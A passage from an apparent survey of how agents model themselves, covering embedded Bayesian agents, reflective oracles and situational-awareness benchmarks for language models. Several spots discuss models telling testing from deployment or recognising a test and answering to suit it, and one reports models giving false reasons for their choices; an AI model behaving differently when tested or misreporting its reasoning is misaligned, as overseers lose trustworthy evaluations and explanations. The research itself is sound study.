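If the agent cooperates, it can rule out the two universes in which it defects. The other two then have probabilities q and 1 − q, so cooperating is worth 3q + 1.5(1 − q) = 1.5 + 1.5q. By the same reasoning, defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. The agent cooperates if q is above 3/7, or about 0.43. When q is 0.5, cooperating is worth 2.25 and defecting is worth 2.

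This agrees with the threshold of 5/7 for an imperfect copy, because an opponent who copies the agent with probability 3/7 and otherwise tosses a coin makes the same choice with probability 3/7 + 2/7 = 5/7. The copying threshold depends on the payoffs, and would rise from 3/7 to 1/2 if 3, 1, 5 and 0 were replaced with the 2, 1, 3 and 0 that Meulemans and colleagues use.

The agent's action doesn't affect the opponent's in any of these universes. The two actions are linked only by the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in. A causal decision theorist, who wouldn't treat the action as evidence, would defect even if q were 1.

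Since an agent can't condition on an action that it is certain not to take, Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty": the agent must give every possible history some probability. Even then, the agent's choice can depend on how it divides a very small probability. Suppose it is 99% sure that it will defect, split equally between facing a copy of itself and facing a random opponent. Of the remaining 1%, it gives a tenth to cooperating with a copy that also cooperates and nine tenths to cooperating with a random opponent. Cooperating is then worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.65 and defecting is worth 2, so the agent defects, even though it thinks its opponent is about as likely to be a copy as not.

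### How strongly beliefs about self and world are linked

To measure the link, Meulemans and colleagues split each universe λ into a policy π and an environment ν and compare the probability of the pair with what it would be if the two were independent:

S(λ) = log [w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν))]

They call this the degree of functional similarity. In the universe where both players cooperate, the agent's policy has a total probability of 1/2 and the opponent's cooperation has q/2. If these were independent, the pair would have probability q/4. Its actual probability is q/2, twice as much, so S is 1 bit. S is also 1 bit in the universe where both defect, and 0 in the two with a random opponent. The average is q bits, so this agent cooperates when the average is above 3/7 of a bit. Strictly, the definition requires each universe to give every action a nonzero probability, but very small probabilities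 barely affect these numbers. When S is zero in every universe, the embedded agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one.

A link also affects how quickly the agent learns. The embedded agent's total prediction error in universe λ is at most −log w(λ). For a decoupled agent that starts with the same separate beliefs about π and ν, the bound is −log [w(π) × w(ν)], so the two bounds differ by S(λ). If q is 1/2 and both players cooperate, the bound is 2 bits for the embedded agent and 3 bits for the decoupled one. The actual errors may be well below these bounds, and where S is negative the embedded agent has the higher bound. But on average over all universes, weighted by their initial probabilities, the linked beliefs predict at least as well as the separate ones.

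Some links are misleading. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that S measures any dependence in the agent's beliefs, whether or not it comes from similar programs. Suppose a robot thinks that its brakes are faulty with probability 0.5, that robots with faulty brakes ask for a check 90% of the time, and that other robots ask 10% of the time. A fault has utility −10, and a check adds 2 whether or not there is a fault. If the robot asks, its estimated probability of a fault rises to 0.9, so asking has expected utility −9 + 2 = −7. If it doesn't ask, the probability falls to 0.1, so the expected utility is −1. The robot therefore doesn't ask, even though a check would help it. If all the robots reason like this, none of them asks, so asking isn't really a sign of a fault, but a robot that never asks can't find this out.

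The argument for expecting genuine links is that universes with similar agents are simpler. A program that simulates two copies of an agent can use the same code twice, so it is shorter than one that simulates two different agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent whose initial beliefs favour short programs, as AIXI's do, always has a positive average S. This doesn't show that such agents would cooperate, because the average may be far below 3/7 of a bit.

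### What happens when embedded agents meet

In the 1990s, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that decoupled Bayesian agents with a grain of truth eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium in repeated games where everyone sees every move. In the corresponding result for embedded agents, they approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it, and what happens doesn't contradict those beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are optimal given the agents' true similarities, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents approach one only under additional conditions. When agents can't see everything, the equilibrium is again subjective and also allows correlations between the agents' private observations.

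The difference between subjective and true similarity matters even for exact copies. Suppose two copies play the dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each assigns probability 0.2 to the other being a copy and 0.8 to the other always defecting. Cooperating is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and defecting is worth 1, so both defect. A copy and a constant defector would both have defected, so neither agent learns which one it faces, and they can defect forever without discovering that they are copies.

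If the alternative to a copy is a random player, the same agents do learn. A copy always matches the agent's defection, while a random player matches it half the time. One round of mutual defection therefore raises the probability of a copy from 0.2 to 1/3, and a second raises it to 1/2. As long as each agent remains equally unsure of its own next action, cooperating requires a probability above 3/7, so both cooperate from the third round on. Embedded reasoning thus makes cooperation possible where a decoupled agent would always defect, but whether the agents cooperate depends on which alternatives to a copy they consider possible.

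### Models of the environment, the agent and both together

A model that predicts actions and observations together doesn't necessarily tell an agent everything it might want to know about itself. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three models by what one supplies and what they predict. For the courier system, which recommends North unless a customer mentions a delay, they answer different questions:

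| Model | Supplied | Predicted | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Future actions | Future observations | How many parcels would be late if I recommended South? |
| Agent | Future observations | Future actions | What would I recommend if a customer mentioned a delay? |
| Joint | Nothing | Future actions and observations | What will I recommend tomorrow, and will the parcels be on time? |

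The agent model is the closest of the three to policy awareness, since it covers what the agent would do after each possible observation. But a competitor that has studied the courier system's recommendations may also have an excellent agent model of it, so self-knowledge again requires the system to take the model to be about itself.

The three models also need to retain different information about the past. Baltieri and colleagues define a state of the environment model as a set of histories that give the same predictions of future observations for every sequence of future actions. They define the states of the other two models in the same way, using what each one predicts. Their example is a hidden bit that the agent can reset with a fair coin toss or leave alone. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit.

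Suppose the reading is right 80% of the time. After a reset and one reading of 1, the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.8. If the agent leaves the bit alone and keeps reading 1, the probability rises to 0.94, then 0.98, and so on without reaching 1. Each value gives a different prediction, so the environment model needs infinitely many states. But a simple controller that never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row can have an agent model with finitely many states. The joint model of that controller and the bit has five states.

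The joint model is so small because it leaves out whatever the agent never does. If the courier system has never recommended South, its joint model contains North's on-time rate but nothing about South. Baltieri and colleagues handle such gaps by adding a special output that means "unsupported". After an unsupported action, the model gives only that output. They prove that the joint model fully determines the environment and agent models once those are restricted in this way. It doesn't in general determine the unrestricted models.

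An embedded agent's ρ is a joint model, so the same limit applies to what the agent can learn from experience. The agent avoids undefined answers only because its initial beliefs give every action some probability, and it can't check those beliefs for actions it never takes. Even the answers it does learn depend on how it currently behaves. In the casino example, a gambler who always follows their inclination will learn that both machines pay out 10% of the time. That is accurate for this gambler, but someone who played the less tempting machine would win half the time.

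### Whether capable agents must model themselves

Meulemans and colleagues show what agents with a self-model can do. Other researchers have tried to prove that any sufficiently capable agent must have certain internal models. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses bets to do this. A tester specifies a sequence of actions and an event, and the agent bets on whether the event will follow the actions. The agent's regret is 1 minus the ratio of its chance of winning to the best possible chance.

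If the event has a probability of 0.9 and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, it wins with probability 0.9 − 0.8w, so its regret is 0.8w/0.9, or about 0.89w. An agent with regret below 0.05 must therefore make the wrong bet less than 6% of the time. When the probability is close to one half, an agent can often make the wrong bet and still have low regret, because both bets are about equally good.

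A series of bets can reveal more precisely what the agent expects. Suppose North delivers 90% of its parcels on time, and for each k from 0 to 10 the agent bets on whether more than k of the next ten will be on time. The best bet is "more than k" for k from 0 to 8, and "at most k" for 9 and 10. Nayebi's formula subtracts one half from the number of "more than k" bets and divides by ten, giving an estimate of 8.5/10 = 0.85. With 100 parcels, the estimate is 0.895. If an agent has low average regret, anyone who can see its bets can use this method to recover its model of what each action does. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can observe them and get from any state to any other, and that the rules don't change over time.

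When the agent can't observe everything, low regret requires memory. Suppose two conversations end with the same question about North, but in one the customer mentioned earlier that North's drivers were on strike. The chance that a parcel arrives on time is 0.9 without a strike and 0.1 with one. An agent that doesn't distinguish the two conversations will bet the same way in both, and its average regret will be 0.89/2, or about 0.44.

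None of this requires the agent to predict its own actions. In Nayebi's bets, the tester supplies the actions and the agent predicts what follows, so the results concern environment models. Predicting the effects of its actions does involve the agent modelling some facts about itself, such as how far a robot's arm can reach. But knowing what would happen if it recommended South is different from knowing whether it will recommend South.

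A tester could add bets about the agent's own future actions, and the same arithmetic would apply. But an agent that bets it will recommend North tomorrow can win by recommending North, so low regret might show only that the agent acts to match its bets. Nayebi stresses that to perform well, an agent needs to make only the distinctions that its tasks test.

One of Nayebi's results comes close to situational awareness. If the right bet depends on which of several regimes an agent is in, an agent with low regret must have some internal state that tracks the regime. Nayebi compares such states to emotions, though he doesn't claim that the agent feels anything. The regimes could be testing and ordinary use. If its tasks rewarded different answers in the two, a low-regret agent would need to tell them apart wherever its history allows, but it wouldn't need to know that it was the one being tested.

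Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) argue in *Why is anything conscious?* that learning under natural selection produces a hierarchy of selves, which they describe in terms of "causal identities". A causal identity is a policy that separates the effects of someone's interventions from similar events that the learner merely observes. An organism with a first-order self can make this distinction for its own interventions.

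For example, suppose a mouse hears rustling, which comes from its own steps 90% of the time and from a cat the other 10%. The mouse loses 1 point if it flees and 20 points if it ignores a cat. If it can't tell the sounds apart, it does best by always fleeing, which loses 1 point each time, because ignoring every sound would lose 2 points on average. If it recognises its own steps, it flees only from the cat and loses 0.1 points per sound on average.

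A second-order self includes a prediction of how someone else models you, as when the mouse considers where the cat expects it to run. A third-order self adds another layer. Bennett and colleagues suggest that sophisticated predation is one of the pressures that produce these higher orders. They also argue that subjective experience requires a first-order self, but one can accept the definitions without that claim.

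The proofs assume a learner that generalises optimally by choosing the "weakest" policy that works, meaning the one that leaves the most further commitments open. They also assume that the mouse can represent the difference between its own steps and the cat's (the scale precondition) and that the difference matters to it (the incentive precondition). Under these assumptions, it isn't surprising that the mouse learns the difference. It is less clear how often the assumptions hold, particularly for AI systems, whose training may not favour the weakest policies.

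The resulting self-models are also limited. A mouse with a first-order self has to know what its steps sound like, but it doesn't have to know whether it is about to take one. A second-order self is closer to a predictive self-model, because the mouse can't work out where the cat expects it to run without some idea of where it usually runs.

### An agent that does the opposite of what it predicts

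An agent in front of two open boxes can defy a prediction that it sees, and an agent can defy any prediction program in the same way. Suppose a program P takes any agent's code and predicts whether the agent will go left or right. A programmer can then write an agent that runs P on its own code and does the opposite of what P predicts. If P never answers, the agent never moves and there is no prediction. So no program can correctly predict every agent. This is a diagonal argument, like the one Alan Turing used to show that no program can decide for every program whether it will halt.

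The predictor P could still be right about every agent that doesn't consult it, and few agents have a reason to contradict their own predictions. But in matching pennies, a player whose opponent also runs P should do the opposite of what P predicts the player will do.

Switching to probabilities doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the agent asks whether its probability of going left is above one half, goes right if the answer is "yes", and goes left if it is "no". An answer of "yes" makes the probability 0, and an answer of "no" makes it 1, so either answer would be false.

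Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this in 2015 with reflective oracles. An oracle, in this sense, is an imaginary device that a program can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. For programs that always give an output, its rules are:

- If the probability is above the threshold in the question, it answers "yes".
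- If the probability is below the threshold, it answers "no".
- If the two are equal, it may answer at random, with any odds.

The contrary agent is now consistent. If the oracle answers "yes" half of the time, the agent goes left with probability exactly one half, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random. With a threshold of 0.7, the oracle would have to answer "no" with probability 0.7, so that the agent goes left with probability 0.7. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can satisfy all such requirements at once.

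The oracle restores consistency, but the contrary agent still doesn't know which way it will go. It can be aware of its policy, in that it knows it goes left half of the time, but its best guess about any particular move is right only half of the time.

Reflective oracles are also hard to compute. Jan Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that some are "limit computable", which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though there may be no way to tell when it has settled. For example, one could guess that a program will never halt and change the guess if it does. The final guess is always right, but a program that has run for a million steps may still halt on the next one. No one could therefore run an agent with a reflective oracle exactly, but it can serve as an ideal to compare real agents with.

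### Models that contain themselves

The grain of truth is hard to achieve for a related reason. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might be following, and each works out its best reply. If the first agent's reply isn't on the second agent's list, the second agent can add it. But this changes the second agent's beliefs, which may change its own best reply to one that isn't on the first agent's list. In rock-paper-scissors the replies soon repeat, but when policies depend on a long history, there may always be another policy to add.

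AIXI has this problem even though it considers an enormous class of environments. That class includes the part of AIXI that predicts its percepts, but not the complete agent, which uses those predictions to choose the best plan. AIXI therefore assigns zero probability to any world that contains another AIXI.

A solution requires a class of hypotheses that includes the agents that reason with it. Reflective oracles make this possible for decoupled agents, and Meulemans and colleagues extend the result to embedded agents. They also prove that an alternative exists, called the reflective universal inductor. It is a predictor that the programs in its own list of hypotheses can query.

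Real agents face a simpler limit because their memory and time are finite. A complete record of the contents of an n-bit memory takes up all n bits, leaving no room for anything else. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to decide, and those steps include a full step-by-step simulation of its own deliberation. The simulation has to reproduce all 100 steps, including the simulation nested within them, so the agent can't finish in time to use the result.

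These limits apply to exact simulation, and an agent can often predict its own actions without simulating itself exactly. The courier system might have billions of weights, but if its self-model includes the simple rule it follows, it can predict its next recommendation without simulating any of them.

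## Turning the definitions into tests for language models

To test whether a language model meets any of these definitions, a tester has to replace each part of a causal game with an imperfect substitute that the model can read or write. The prompt stands in for the game, and the model's output for its decision. Chen and colleagues, who made the first large attempt, also treat a change in the output's meaning as a change in the model's policy.

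### From a game to a score

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model believes S, the statement that the model is taking an honesty test. Under the response-based definition, the tester needs three prompts: one that leaves S open, one that states that S is true and one that states that S is false.

| Part of the definition | Stand-in | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| The game | A description in the prompt | The model may misread the description or not believe it |
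| Observing S | A sentence that states S | The sentence may change the output for reasons unrelated to S |
| The decision | The model's text, or the letter of an option | The model may prefer option A or break the required format |
| Utility | Points in the prompt, or an answer key | The model may not want the points |
| A fixed setting of the noise | Repeated runs, or a setting that removes most of the randomness | The tester can't always replay one run with a single change |

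The last loss affects the counterfactuals. The definition concerns what would have changed in a particular run with the noise held fixed, but the tester can measure only an average effect across runs. Suppose a model reports "high" in 70% of runs when the prompt states that S is true and in 60% when it states that S is false. Changing the statement about S could then have changed the report in as few as 10% of runs or as many as 70%.

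Chen and colleagues simplify further by turning each of their ten concepts into a set of two-option questions and counting how often a model picks the right option. To score situational awareness, they therefore compare each answer with an answer key, not with what the model would do if someone told it its situation.

### Ten concepts and the questions that stand for them

The benchmark has 11,097 questions adapted from eight existing datasets. The ten models are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview, o1-mini, two sizes of Llama 3.1, two Mistral models and InternLM2.5.

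| Concept | Dataset and number of questions | Typical question | Does it test the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | SAD, 1,000 | How should you, given your situation, get more people to cultivate virtue? | Partly: it is about the model, but there is no informed condition |
| Sequential planning | PlanBench, 785 | Is this delivery plan valid? | No: the model checks a plan and doesn't carry one out |
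| Belief | FanToM, 870 | What does a character who missed part of a conversation believe? | No: the belief is someone else's |
| Intention | IntentionQA, 1,000 | Why did a customer buy these two card holders? | No: the intention is someone else's |
| Self-reflection | FanToM, 870 | What would a character believe if he had heard everything? | No: the model doesn't assess a decision of its own |
| Self-improvement | PlanBench, 785 | Your plan failed. Which plan is correct? | No: the prompt supplies "your plan" |
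| Deception | TruthfulQA, 817 | Which of these two statements is true? | No |
| Known knowns | PopQA-TP, 3,350 | Who produced this film? (in several wordings) | Mostly |
| Known unknowns | SelfAware, 1,000 | Do you know the answer to this unanswerable question? | Only half of it |
| Harm | WMDP, 620 | What could someone do with another person's secret key? | No |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average score of 76.5%, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-4o averaged 72.6% and o1-preview 72.4%. Six of the ten models scored 70% or lower. All ten did well on intention, and the two o1 models had an advantage in planning.

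These averages are hard to interpret because a high score means different things on different datasets. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, an agent deceives another when it intentionally makes the other believe something false that it doesn't believe itself. A model that picks the false statement in TruthfulQA may simply be mistaken, and a capable deceiver with no reason to lie in a quiz could get full marks. Chen and colleagues describe a high score on this dataset as a sign of truthfulness, yet it raises a model's overall score for self-consciousness. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone cause harm with biological, chemical or computer weapons, but a model can have that knowledge without ever leaving anyone worse off.

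On known unknowns, accuracy ranged from 23.4% to 83.3%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet again scoring highest. Chen and colleagues kept only questions that have no answer, such as one that asks how long a group of friends took to recycle some paper but gives only the weights, so a program that always replied "I do not know" would score 100%. The differences in accuracy may therefore reflect how cautious the models are, which is close to Chen and colleagues' own interpretation. To test whether a model knows its own limits, the dataset would also need questions the model can answer and questions that people can answer but the model can't.

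Known knowns were the weakest concept, with scores below the 50% guessing baseline. The questions come from the five categories where models had done worst in the original dataset, and each has up to ten rewordings. If a model has to get every wording right, 50% is the wrong baseline. Random guessing would get all of three wordings right only 12.5% of the time, and a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each of ten wordings right would get all ten right only 35% of the time. A score below 50% could therefore be far better than guessing. The wrong option also changes between wordings in the printed example, so a model may fail because one wrong name is more plausible than another.

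The situational awareness questions are the only ones that require a model to work out what it can do in its own position. In the question about virtue, the right answer is for the model to tell everyone it talks to that virtue is important, because a model influences people through conversation. But a person who knows what chatbots do could answer correctly on a chatbot's behalf. Meertens and colleagues want an evaluation of awareness to cover several dimensions and predict how well a system will perform its tasks. The separate scores cover several dimensions, but mostly not the ones their names suggest.

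### Looking for the concepts inside the models

Chen and colleagues also searched for the ten concepts in the internal states of four of the open models. They gave a model each question with the right or the wrong answer and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each attention head (one of the components that combine information from different parts of the text) had its own probe, trained on four fifths of the questions and tested on the rest.

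In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 such heads, most concepts were easiest to read in layers 10 to 16 of 32 and harder after that. For belief and self-reflection, the probes did well in the middle layers and poorly at both ends, while for planning they did about equally well throughout. The four models had similar patterns, which Chen and colleagues attribute to their similar architectures.

A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about which answer is right. For the question about card holders, this is information about why someone would buy them, so it isn't evidence that the model represents an intention of its own. The right answer to every known-unknowns question is "I do not know", so a probe could succeed just by detecting those words.

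Next, Chen and colleagues tried to strengthen the concepts by changing the activations while the model ran. One method takes the average activations for right answers, a⁺, and for wrong answers, a⁻, and adds

Δh = α(a⁺ − a⁻)

to the activations of a head, where α sets the strength. The other method uses the direction that the probe learned. They tried both on three models and four concepts, with strengths up to 35. Small changes, of strength 5 or less, sometimes helped a little. Large ones did serious damage, and Mistral-Nemo's accuracy on belief and intention sometimes fell to zero. A model that had merely lost the information would still get about half of these questions right by guessing. Zero means that it always chose the wrong option or no longer gave an answer in the required form. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was the most stable.

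Fine-tuning worked better. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 540 belief questions and, separately, on about 1,360 planning questions. Its accuracy rose on both concepts, and the probes improved most clearly in its last three layers. But the training and test questions came from the same datasets and had the same format, so the model may have become better at questions about who heard which part of a conversation without learning anything about its own beliefs.

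### The Situational Awareness Dataset and later tests

All ten models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. The part of the benchmark with the most recent scores is the Situational Awareness Dataset, or SAD, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues released in 2024. It has more than 12,000 questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* lists 16 subtasks in seven categories:

- facts about language models and about the model itself
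- influence, meaning what the model can affect from its position
- introspection, such as counting the tokens in a prompt
- stages, meaning whether a piece of text comes from training, testing or deployment
- self-recognition, meaning whether the model can pick out text it wrote
- identity leverage, meaning instructions that a model can follow only if it knows which model it is
- anti-imitation, meaning tasks in which copying the patterns of human text leads to the wrong output

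Chen and colleagues used four subtasks, drawn from facts, influence and stages. They wanted to ask every model identical questions, so they left out the ones that depend on which model is answering. The omitted questions come closest to self-location.

TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness*, a page that tracks scores on a smaller version of SAD, had these results in April 2026:

| Model | Released | Score |
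|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 61% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 67% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2025 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 85% |

The best score on SAD has risen by 24 points since GPT-4, though not every newer model improved on older ones. Some of the rise may be due to data contamination, which Li and colleagues list among the main problems in measuring awareness. SAD has been public since 2024, so later models may have been trained on its questions.

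They also list sensitivity to wording, which can instead lower scores. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), rewording SAD's questions about stages lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 16 to 17 points, and some rewordings lowered Gemma 3 4B's by 30 points. A model's accuracy could fall below chance on reworded questions even though a probe trained only on the original prompts still separated the two kinds of situation almost perfectly. A low score therefore shows that the information didn't determine the answer, which is what matters under a definition based on decisions, but the model may still contain the information.

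SAD barely tests policy awareness, which requires a model to predict what it would do. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) tested 15 models on this in three ways. In the first, a model lists five words it associates with a target word. In a separate session, it predicts which of several words it put on the list. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time. Ezra and colleagues compare this with 50% for guessing, but a program that always predicted "no" would also beat 50%, because most of the words they offered were not on the lists. The models tended to predict "yes" too often.

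In the second test, a model predicts whether it will answer a request that may be improper, then receives the request and judges whether it answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro's prediction agreed with its later judgement only 32% of the time. Nearly all models erred mostly by predicting a refusal and then answering. In the third test, models ranked four exam questions by how difficult they would find them. The larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order. Models that reason at length before answering got 88% of the exam questions right, against 80% for their counterparts, but were no better at ranking difficulty.

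These tests imperfectly measure the agreement condition for policy awareness. If a model's list varies between sessions and includes "beach" 60% of the time, its prediction of "beach" would be correct only 60% of the time, even if it had perfect self-knowledge. The tests don't measure the response condition, because they never change the model's policy.

Ackerman's Delegate Game is a better test of known unknowns than a set of unanswerable questions. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), a model either answers each of a series of hard questions or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The team does best if the model passes the teammate the questions it would get wrong itself. Ackerman compared these choices with the model's earlier answers to the same questions, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. The correlation was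 above zero for many of the 17 models tested but never exceeded about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests that the models made some limited use of knowledge about their own limits.

### Inferring self-awareness from a guessing game

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) takes its test from game theory. Each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the closest guess to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects random guesses, which average 50, should guess about 33. Someone who expects opponents to reason that far should guess about 22, and so on down to 0, the Nash equilibrium. A low guess therefore suggests that a player expects its opponents to reason through many steps.

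Kim gave 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three versions of a game description that differed only in whether the opponents were humans (A), "other AI models" (B) or "AI models like you" (C). Each model played each version 50 times in October 2025, for 4,200 trials in all. Kim counts a model as self-aware if its median guesses satisfy A > B ≥ C and the drop from A to B is statistically significant.

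By this criterion, 21 of the 28 models were self-aware. Twelve guessed 0 against both kinds of AI, and the other nine made intermediate guesses that fell from A to B to C.

| Model | Humans | Other AIs | AIs "like you" | Self-aware by Kim's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 21 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 | No |
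| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 | No |

Kim concludes that self-awareness emerges as models become more capable, and that self-aware models consider themselves the most rational players, followed by other AIs and then humans.

The criterion is too weak to support the first conclusion. Because C may equal B, a model can pass without responding to the words "like you". In all 50 trials of each version, o1 guessed 0 against AIs, whether or not they were like it. It did distinguish humans from AIs, which requires beliefs about both but not about itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the same distinction but failed because one median was half a point too high.

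Only the drop from B to C could be evidence of self-modelling, and it is small. The median fell in nine of the 21 models according to the paper's table, or eight according to its text. The mean fell in 20 of the 21, but usually by only a few points. Kim acknowledges that models already guessing 0 can't go lower, and that "like you" and other features of the prompts may influence the results.

A simpler explanation is that the models repeat a common belief that AIs are highly rational. People also act on this belief. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-player version of the game for money. The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share guessing 0 rose from 4% to 15%, and six of the 11 who guessed 0 against the AIs mentioned the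 models' ability to reason. The students overestimated the models, which both guessed 50. Since humans also guess lower against AIs, a model can do so without thinking of itself as an AI.

This comparison has its own weakness, because the students always played against humans first and may have learned from practice. When the one session that began with this version of the game was excluded, the difference in average guesses fell from 6 points to 4 and was no longer significant. The increase in guesses of 0 remained but was only marginally significant.

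Guessing 0 is also a strange sign of self-recognition. If every opponent is an exact copy that makes the same guess, everyone ties whatever the number is. If the copies guess at random from the same distribution, each has the same chance of winning. Guessing 0 makes sense against opponents who are rational but separate, so it's evidence about how a model rates AIs in general. Asking the model what a human should guess against AI models could help separate this explanation from self-recognition. If it recommended the same low number, the explanation wouldn't involve the model's own identity.

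Wording causes similar trouble in *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), where pairs of models receive 10 points in each of 20 rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so a player gets back only 0.8 of each point it contributes, and a selfish player does best to contribute nothing. But if the opponent always contributes the same amount as the player, a player who contributes c points ends the round with 10 − c + 1.6c = 10 + 0.6c, so it should contribute everything.

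Long and Teplica told four models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When the prompt told both players to be selfish, all four models contributed 2 to 3.3 points more per round if told they were playing themselves, which fits reasoning about a copy. When the prompt told both players to pursue the collective good, all four contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less if told they were playing themselves. This doesn't fit reasoning about a copy, because contributing everything is the best way to pursue the collective good against any player.

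A second study reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasons. The effects mostly shrank to less than a point, and for selfish players they became negative in two of the four models. Because the study changed several things at once, it doesn't show which change mattered, but a stable self-model should have persisted through all of them.

### A test of awareness of one's own decision

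A better test would give a model a reason to act differently when a decision is its own, without telling it directly whose decision it is. The following design tests a single running instance of a model and uses the earlier definition of awareness, which is the probability that an agent assigns to facing its own decision.

Two programs, Amber and Blue, choose couriers for a shop. The model under test is Amber in half of the trials and Blue in the other half, and a header on its earlier messages shows which. A rota shows which program will choose today. Only one of two couriers will deliver the parcel on time, and each is equally likely to be the reliable one. The model scores 10 points if the parcel arrives on time and 0 if it doesn't, whichever program chooses. Before the choice, the model may give up 2.5 points to learn which courier is reliable, but it can't tell the other program.

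If the choice is its own, paying the fee of 2.5 gives the model 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 instead of an expected 5 from a blind choice. If the choice belongs to the other program, paying gives it 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 instead of 5. A model that gives probability a to the choice being its own gains 5a − 2.5 on average by paying, so it should pay if a is above 0.5. The threshold is 0.2 for a fee of 1 and 0.8 for a fee of 4, so a model with an awareness of 0.7 would pay 1 or 2.5 but not 4.

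Each trial uses one of four matched prompts. The rota assigns the choice either to the model under test or to the other program, and the prompt either states whose choice it is ("Today's choice is yours") or leaves the model to work it out. Prompts that leave this out need an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as "Today's van is white", because any added sentence may affect the output.

Ackerman uses this kind of control in another game, in which a model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and has to give a different one. In the neutral version, it is told only that the answer was lost in transmission. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the real one, only the increase of 30 percentage points counts, out of a maximum possible increase of 80.

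The control agent is the same model in a separate conversation, where it advises the shop's owner. It sees the same file and says whether Amber, or in other trials Blue, should pay for the information. This requires the same reading and arithmetic but no knowledge of which program it is. Here are some patterns that could result, with invented figures for how often the model pays:

| Own choice, told | Own choice, not told | Other's choice, told | Other's choice, not told | Adviser is right | Conclusion |
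|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 5% | 10% | 95% | Evidence for awareness |
| 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 95% | Evidence against awareness |
| 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 50% | None, since the model may not understand the rota |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | None, since the model pays whoever is choosing |

The informed columns show whether how often a model pays depends on the prompt saying that the choice is its own or the other program's. If it pays equally often in both cases, it may not want the points or may not believe the prompt, and the uninformed columns are then inconclusive. If it does respond, the tester can divide the uninformed difference by the informed one. This gives (90 − 10)/(95 − 5), or about 0.89, in the first row and 0 in the second. With 100 trials per prompt, a model that paid at random would show a difference of more than 14 points between two prompts only about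 one time in twenty, so neither result is likely to be due to chance.

The second row shows the most informative failure. The adviser correctly recommends that Amber pay when Amber is choosing, and the model pays when told that the choice is its own. But the model does not infer "I am choosing" from "Amber is choosing", much like the shopper who knows that someone's sack is torn but does not realise that it is his own.

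A short program that compared the name in the header with the name on the rota would match the first row without knowing anything else about its position. The tester should therefore vary the clues. In some trials the rota could refer to a program as the one that sent the 9.14 message, and in others a notice could announce that Amber and Blue have swapped shifts. A model that knows which program it is should still pay at the right times. If its ratio is close to 1 when the names match and close to 0 with every other clue, it has probably learned to match names, and the result is evidence against awareness.

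## Telling self-knowledge from imitation, inference and test recognition

A model that pays at the right times in the courier test may know which decisions are its own. But it could also pass by repeating what people have written about AI systems, by inferring facts about itself from evidence available to any outsider, or by recognising the test and giving whatever answer suits it. Most experiments that try to separate these possibilities concern introspection, because an introspective report is supposed to draw on information that outsiders lack.

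### Repeating what people write about AI

Models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts and how AI systems work, so a model can give fluent and even correct answers about itself without examining anything. Models can also borrow plausible explanations of their behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an experiment in which the right answer to every multiple-choice example in a prompt was the first option. The models picked up this pattern and chose the first option, but generally gave other reasons for their choices.

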